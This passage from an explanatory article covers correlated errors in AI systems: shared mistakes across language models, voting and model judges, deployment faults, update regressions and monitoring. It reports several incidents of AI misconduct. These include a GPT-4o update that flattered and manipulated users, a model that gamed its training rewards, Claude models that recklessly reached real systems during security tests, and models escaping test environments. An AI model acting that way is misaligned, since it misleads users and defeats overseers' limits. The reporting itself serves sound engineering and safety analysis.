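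The choice of language made almost no difference to which inputs caused joint failures. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust, out of 429 in all. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, did not think it caused the students' shared mistakes.

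Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 400.

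Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when a system has to be extremely reliable. If two programs each failed in one hour out of 10,000 and their failures were independent, they would fail together in one hour out of 100 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours of testing without a joint failure.

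### Shared errors between language models

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, to avoid counting agreement on right answers.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
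|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because good multiple-choice questions include a tempting wrong option. Whatever the cause, a vote fails when most of the models choose the same wrong answer.

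The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% of them got no interview anywhere. With random rankings, that figure would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one model would have been less likely to find another that disagreed than if the models' errors had been independent.

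*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models scored 0.746 on average and a majority vote beat 11 of them, so voting would have helped someone who had to pick a model blindly. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, which is right for anyone who knows which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers take this as a sign of collective knowledge, but 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

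Models' errors can be almost perfectly correlated when the models share a tendency. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on whether to buy or sell large American stocks. When all three gave advice on the same stock, they nearly always recommended buying. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model. A majority vote of three independent voters, each as accurate as a single model, would have been right 64.9% of the time.

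Three advisers who always say "buy" will be right and wrong together, so the correlation here mostly reflects their shared optimism. The sample is also small, with 177 cases from one person's trading records, many from overlapping periods and similar technology companies.

### How much error a very large committee keeps

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate what would remain if a committee could grow without limit. Their simplest model gives each member a hidden score on every case:

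score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Both parts vary from case to case along a standard bell curve. A member is right if its score is below a cut-off, which is 0.84 for a member that is right 80% of the time. In a very large committee, half of the members' own parts are above zero and half are below. Most members are therefore right when √ρ × shared part is below 0.84, so the vote is wrong when the shared part exceeds 0.84 ÷ √ρ.

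| Correlation of hidden scores | Error rate of one member | Error rate of an unlimited committee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The correlation between hidden scores is higher than the correlation between right and wrong answers, so these figures cannot be substituted for those in the variance formula. *Odds Law* adds that the remaining error comes only from cases where the shared part makes most members wrong. If the shared part never pushed members' accuracy below 55%, for example, a large enough vote would give the right answer.

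To measure the correlation, Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Pairs of open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. When one model judged the same cases repeatedly, the typical correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three answers was hardly better than a single answer.

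This is compatible with the result for o4-mini, because repetition reduces only the variation between answers to the same question. A model that nearly always gives the same verdict on a case, like Model A in the benchmark example, has little variation to remove.

If approving a faulty program does much more harm than rejecting a good one, it makes sense to require four approvals out of five rather than a simple majority. On new cases, setting the required number of votes according to the harm each kind of mistake does reduced the average loss by 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for the measured correlations increased the reduction to 16%.

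### Models that judge other models

Many developers use one language model to check the work of another. The check fails when both make the same mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT model grading clinical text written by another GPT model may give high scores to errors that neither can recognise.

Kim and colleagues observed the effect on their leaderboards by having one model judge the others, with its own answers as the answer key. When a model gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the judge marked it as correct, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge. Stronger models lost marks because the judge rejected their right answers where its own were wrong. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be right.

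Using a different or better judge may not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of general language models and decision models were correlated, and the correlation remained when the researchers used each company's higher-tier version. Some of the apparent errors may be cases on which the human raters disagreed.

There is also evidence that different models' mistakes can differ. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked the work of AI agents. The average overlap was 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But a low overlap does not prove that the errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all the errors either judge made, two independent judges would have an overlap of about 5%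 if each were wrong 10% of the time, and about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time.

Giving a judge more information can help it find errors that it misses when asked repeatedly. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw only an answer checked it three times and found no error, although human annotators had marked one. The judge needed the source from which the answer came, but about a tenth of it, the part nearest to the claims in question, gave almost all the benefit.

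### What makes errors less alike

Members of an ensemble can differ in many ways, and each difference separates only some errors.

| What differs | Errors it can separate | Errors that remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Chance slips in a single answer | Everything the model has learned wrongly |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one data set | Conditions that neither data set covers |
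| Learning method | Patterns that one method cannot represent | Mistakes in data that both methods use |
| Sensor | A camera dazzled by the sun while a radar works normally | An object hidden from both sensors |
| A check that does not learn | Mistakes that come from training | A wrong specification |

Choosing models from different companies is a weak form of diversity. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 2 points more often on the other, after allowing for other features such as accuracy. Most of the agreement on wrong answers remained even when the models came from different companies. Knight and Leveson recommend following hardware designers, who work out how several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make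 the designs differ.

One could check the runway-sign detector by comparing the camera's output with the aircraft's position on an airport map. A faded sign or low sun would not affect the map, but an error in the map would affect the comparison, and someone would have to keep the map up to date. For mathematics, Nitarach suggests running code that tests whether a proposed answer meets the problem's conditions. This could identify a correct answer that most attempts had missed, but the paper did not test such a check.

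A developer who wants diverse models often has to include some that are less accurate than the best one. This can still be worthwhile when the outputs are numbers to be averaged. If a model's errors have a variance of 1 and no bias, averaging it with an equally accurate model leaves a variance of 0.95 when their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it instead with an unbiased, independent model whose variance is twice as large leaves (1 + 2) ÷ 4, or 0.75. Adding an independent model gives a lower variance than using the first model alone, as long as the added model's variance is less than three times that of the first.

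In a vote, similar models can also outnumber the rest. If five of seven models come from one family and share their mistakes, the other two can never outvote them. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes letting each family vote internally and then cast a single vote. This helps when the families differ in size and each is right more often than not. Families of equal size already have equal weight in an ordinary vote, so the method does not help with them.

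### Stopping when the members disagree

Two members cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, but the disagreement can signal an error. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and a lasting disagreement between them disconnected the system so that backup procedures could take over. Neither arrangement can detect a mistake that both programs make in the same way.

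The method also needs a safe state. A train can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Each added detector also brings more false alarms. If two detectors each miss 1% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, and their errors are independent, stopping whenever either raises an alarm reduces misses to 0.01% but nearly doubles false alarms.

### Actions that nobody can undo

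Averaging works on answers because a developer can collect many of them before using any. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, since it usually can't return to the starting point and try again. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a file, the file is lost even if the agent would have kept it in ten other runs.

A developer can still hold the vote before each action. The agent proposes its next step several times, and the system carries out only the most common proposal. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a random, irreversible mistake, a single run has a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Taking the majority of five independent proposals at every step reduces that chance to about 0.1%, but uses five times the computation. If a shared cause makes all five proposals wrong at 0.5% of steps, the chance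 of at least one mistake is still about 39%, and adding more proposals would hardly reduce it.

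## Errors introduced in deployment and maintenance

A model can pass every test before release and still develop systematic errors later. This can happen because the world changes while the model stays the same, or because engineers break something when they change the model, its settings or the software that runs it.

### When the cases change

The sign reader that fails only on snow-covered signs gets worse when its owner drives into the mountains, although nobody has altered it. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, divide the effect of such a distribution shift into two parts:

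change in average error = effect of the new mix of cases + effect of the new right answers

Suppose a fraud detector misclassifies 1% of shop purchases and 5% of online purchases, and online purchases grow from 20% to 60% of the total. Its average error rate rises from 1.8% to 3.4%, entirely because the mix of purchases changed. If thieves then change their methods, so that some kinds of purchase that used to be innocent now indicate fraud, the error rate on online purchases might rise to 8%. This change in the correct answers would add another 1.8 points to the average, bringing it to 5.2%.

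The two parts need different remedies. More examples of online purchases, even old ones, would help with the first. Old examples would make the second worse, because they train the detector to treat the thieves' new methods as legitimate.

Companies often learn late that a deployed model has become less accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of loans, where a default may come months after the decision to lend. In the meantime, the paper explains, companies watch for changes in the inputs, but these are only weakly related to losses of accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that many detectors raise false alarms when a shift does no harm. An alternative is to track how much several models disagree about the new cases, though this misses errors that all the models share.

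### Changed input formats

Errors can also arise before the data reach the model. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) lists format changes that produce no error message, late data, and requests sent to the wrong version of a model. The article gives no figures to support the claim in its title.

Suppose a hospital laboratory starts reporting blood sugar in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal reading of 90 becomes 5, which a model trained on the old unit would treat as dangerously low. Every patient's reading is wrong by the same factor, so repeating the blood test would not reveal the mistake.

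A simple program could reject a blood sugar of 5 as impossible in the old unit, but not a body weight of 68 after a change from pounds to kilograms, since some patients do weigh 68 pounds. The average recorded weight would fall by more than half overnight, though, so it makes sense to check averages as well as single values.

### An error that the daily total hides

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or 20 on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 errors. A common rule is to sound an alarm when the daily total is more than three standard deviations above average, which here is about 33 errors, or 3.3%. Chance alone would set off this alarm a little less than once a year.

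Now suppose the error rate rises to 20% in a group that makes up 5% of cases:

| | Cases per day | Usual errors | Errors after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 29 (2.9%) |

On a typical day, the overall error rate stays below the 3.3% limit and no alarm sounds. The rate will exceed the limit by chance about one day in five, but it will probably be back below the limit the next day, and the staff may dismiss the alarm as a fluctuation. The change is clear within the group, because ten or more errors in a day would have a probability of about one in 20 million if the group's error rate were still 2%.

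Counting errors by the week also helps. The usual weekly total is 140, and the alarm limit, three standard deviations above that, is about 175. The failing group raises the expected total to 203, so a weekly alarm would almost certainly sound, though it would not show which group had the problem.

Monitoring many groups produces false alarms, as does searching for weak slices. If the company divides its cases into 20 groups of 50 and applies the same rule to each, a group's alarm goes off at four errors. Chance alone would set off at least one alarm on about 30% of days. Raising the threshold to seven errors would reduce false alarms to about one every two years, and the failing group would still set off its alarm on about 90% of days.

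Singh and colleagues describe a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is right 85% of the time in one hospital and 83% in another. The difference may not matter on average but could be harmful within some group of patients. Their method first searches for a group for which the model performs much worse, then for variables that could explain the decline, such as a diagnosis that doctors have begun to record differently. Experts must decide in advance how small a group and how small a decline should trigger an alarm, because staff start to ignore alarms when too many are trivial.

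### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults that made the answers of its Claude models worse during August and early September, although the models themselves had not changed.

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.
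- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, engineers installed a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in an English answer.
- **A compiler bug.** New code for choosing tokens triggered an old bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, and the engineers removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

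Like a race condition, the compiler bug had a fixed cause but looked random. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. The bug occurred only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), so a retry might succeed because it landed in a different batch. Retrying was less useful for the routing fault, because follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server.

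Users began to complain in early August. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only when they became more frequent and persistent later in the month. Its tests had not revealed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the test results were noisy. Each fault also had different symptoms on different types of server, so the complaints did not appear to have a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

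The first fault would have been hard to detect in a test when it affected few requests. Suppose a model normally scores 80% on 1,000 questions. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the score would fall by only 0.64 points, about half its standard error, even if every misrouted request failed. If 16% were misrouted and failed, the score would fall by almost 13 points. At either rate, the test could reveal the fault only if its questions took the same route as customers' requests.

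Anthropic corrected the routing and removed the incorrect setting. It rolled back the code that had triggered the compiler bug and replaced the fast, approximate search for probable tokens with an exact one. It also added a test for out-of-place characters, developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

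A similar problem occurred in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding agent: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter messages. Each affected different users at different times, so the combined effect again looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and engineers discovered its effect only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

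Complaints about declining quality can come from several small problems rather than one large fault. In October 2025, OpenAI's engineers spent a week investigating such complaints about Codex, the company's coding agent. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that they found several small problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users' habits had also changed, and more sessions were so long that the model had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made the model less accurate. That part of the decline was closer to a distribution shift than to a software fault.

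### Updates that break what used to work

An update can make a model better on average and still cause it to get some questions wrong that it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases negative flips. Suppose an old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and its successor answers 850 correctly. If the new model misses 5% of the 800 questions the old one got right, it has broken 40 answers and corrected 90. A customer who relied on some of those 40 answers will notice the new errors more than the overall improvement.

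Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and each newer version failed on 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. Sheng and Lu took only one answer per problem from each version, so some of these failures may be near ties that another minor change would reverse.

Smaller updates tend to break less. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate (the rate at which correct judgments became wrong) of only 2.3%. With another set, most updates made far more of the previously correct judgments wrong, so the damage depends on both the model and how a customer uses it.

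Model updates are especially likely to degrade behaviour that a customer's prompt does not ask for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that updates made results worse in 22.9% of the cases it examined, and that large losses were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left unstated. After one minor update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who needs such a feature can state it in the prompt and test for it after every update.

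### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

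OpenAI's standard tests of the new version gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results and the users' response were positive.

The user trial measured approval partly through the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem. A larger trial would have had the same flaw, like a test of the sign reader on more daytime images.

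After monitoring early use and feedback for two days, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the numerical results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

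### Retraining on the system's own output

Retraining can strengthen an error if the new data contain the system's own output, as with the hiring tool that learned from its own rankings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later models.

The company found the cause by checking which answers mentioned goblins. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Answers in that style therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other answers. A reward designed to encourage the personality gave higher scores to metaphors about creatures.

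Developers had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to the others. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress the model's mentions of goblins. A factual mistake that raters happened to like could spread in the same way, and would be harder to spot than a mention of goblins.

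### A test environment with an open connection

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly, but it believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

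Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company that built the tests. Neither knew about it until July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first review had missed.

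This was a systematic fault that rarely had visible consequences. Reading a random sample of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed all six. A program that tried to contact an outside address before each test would have detected an open connection every time. Checking the configuration is a much more efficient way to find a configuration fault than waiting for its effects.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection. The company now asks partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, and its own software blocks attempts to leave that environment and alerts a person. Prompts must also give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

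### Which response suits which error

| Response | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A momentary disturbance caused the failure | The cause is still there on the next attempt |
| Fallback to another system | Something signals that the main system has failed | Both systems have the same weakness |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A recent change caused the error | The world has changed, not the system |
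| Repair of the cause | Engineers have identified the cause | They have only hidden its effects |
| Regression tests | A change might break something that worked | No test covers the affected behaviour |
| Staged release | The error is obvious in a small share of use | The error is rare, or users like it |

A retry works only on the random part of the failures. If a share s of requests always fails, and each attempt at the others fails with probability r by chance, then after k attempts

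share still failing = s + (1 − s) × rᵏ

Suppose 1% of requests always fail because of their format, and 4% of attempts at the rest time out. About 5% of requests fail on the first attempt, 1.2% after two attempts and 1.0% after three. More attempts can't reduce the failure rate below 1%, because the same input reaches the same faulty program every time. Retrying also requires a sign of failure, such as a timeout, which is missing when the system returns a wrong diagnosis that looks like any other answer.

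A fallback keeps a service going, usually at lower quality. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose laser sensor fails. The train can continue with cameras alone, at a lower speed and a greater distance from obstacles. Sheng and Lu tested a fallback for updates, in which the old model answers the questions that the new one seems most likely to have broken. They found no single warning sign that worked best for every task and update, and using this fallback would mean keeping both models running.

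Rollback can remove an error before anyone understands its cause. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update while still working out what had gone wrong. But rolling back a fraud detector would not help against new thieves, because the older version would face them too. Rollback also discards improvements. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution*, going from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments.

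An error can return if its cause remains. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training because the model had begun to game its rewards. Before resuming from the earlier checkpoint, Anthropic changed the training tasks, since the model would probably have learned to game the same ones again. By contrast, the workaround of December 2024 left the compiler bug in place and hid it for eight months.

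After every change, engineers rerun regression tests, which are cases that an earlier version handled correctly. If a system fails each of 500 such tests 2% of the time by chance, about ten will fail even if the change did no harm. Rerunning the failed tests several times will separate the chance failures from anything the change broke.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first and expands gradually. This limits the damage from large errors but can't quickly reveal small ones. If a new version fails half the time, ten cases will make that obvious. If it raises the error rate from 2% to 3%, it takes about 1,800 cases for the difference to reach three standard deviations. If the whole system handles 1,000 cases a day, a release to 10% of users would take about 18 days to collect that many.

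### Why reacting to every fluctuation makes a system worse

Engineers who have missed a real fault may be tempted to respond to every bad result. Suppose a model predicts delivery times, and its average error each day varies at random around zero with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Every morning an engineer shifts the predictions to cancel the previous day's error. If yesterday's predictions were 5 minutes too early by chance, the engineer makes all of today's 5 minutes later, although nothing was wrong with the model.

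Each correction also cancels the one before it, so only yesterday's chance error carries over:

today's error = today's random error − yesterday's random error

The two are independent, so their variances add to 16 + 16 = 32. The corrections have doubled the variance and raised the standard deviation from 4 minutes to about 5.7.

Smaller corrections do less harm. If the engineer corrects by a fraction a of each day's error, the variance is multiplied by 2 ÷ (2 − a). Correcting by a tenth of the error raises the variance by only about 5%. A lasting offset, such as one from new roadworks, would then shrink by a tenth each day and take about a week to halve. The engineer could also wait 25 days and correct once by the average error, which has a standard deviation of 0.8 minutes.

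Changes to prompts, settings or training data are harder to scale down, and chance can make useless ones look successful. In the system with 1,000 cases a day, about 15% of days have 25 errors or more even when nothing is wrong. If the team rewrites the prompt after each of these days, the next day will usually be better, because an average day has only 20 errors. The team will conclude that the new wording worked and keep it, even if it causes new errors. Running the old and new prompts several times on the same cases would show whether the change made any difference.
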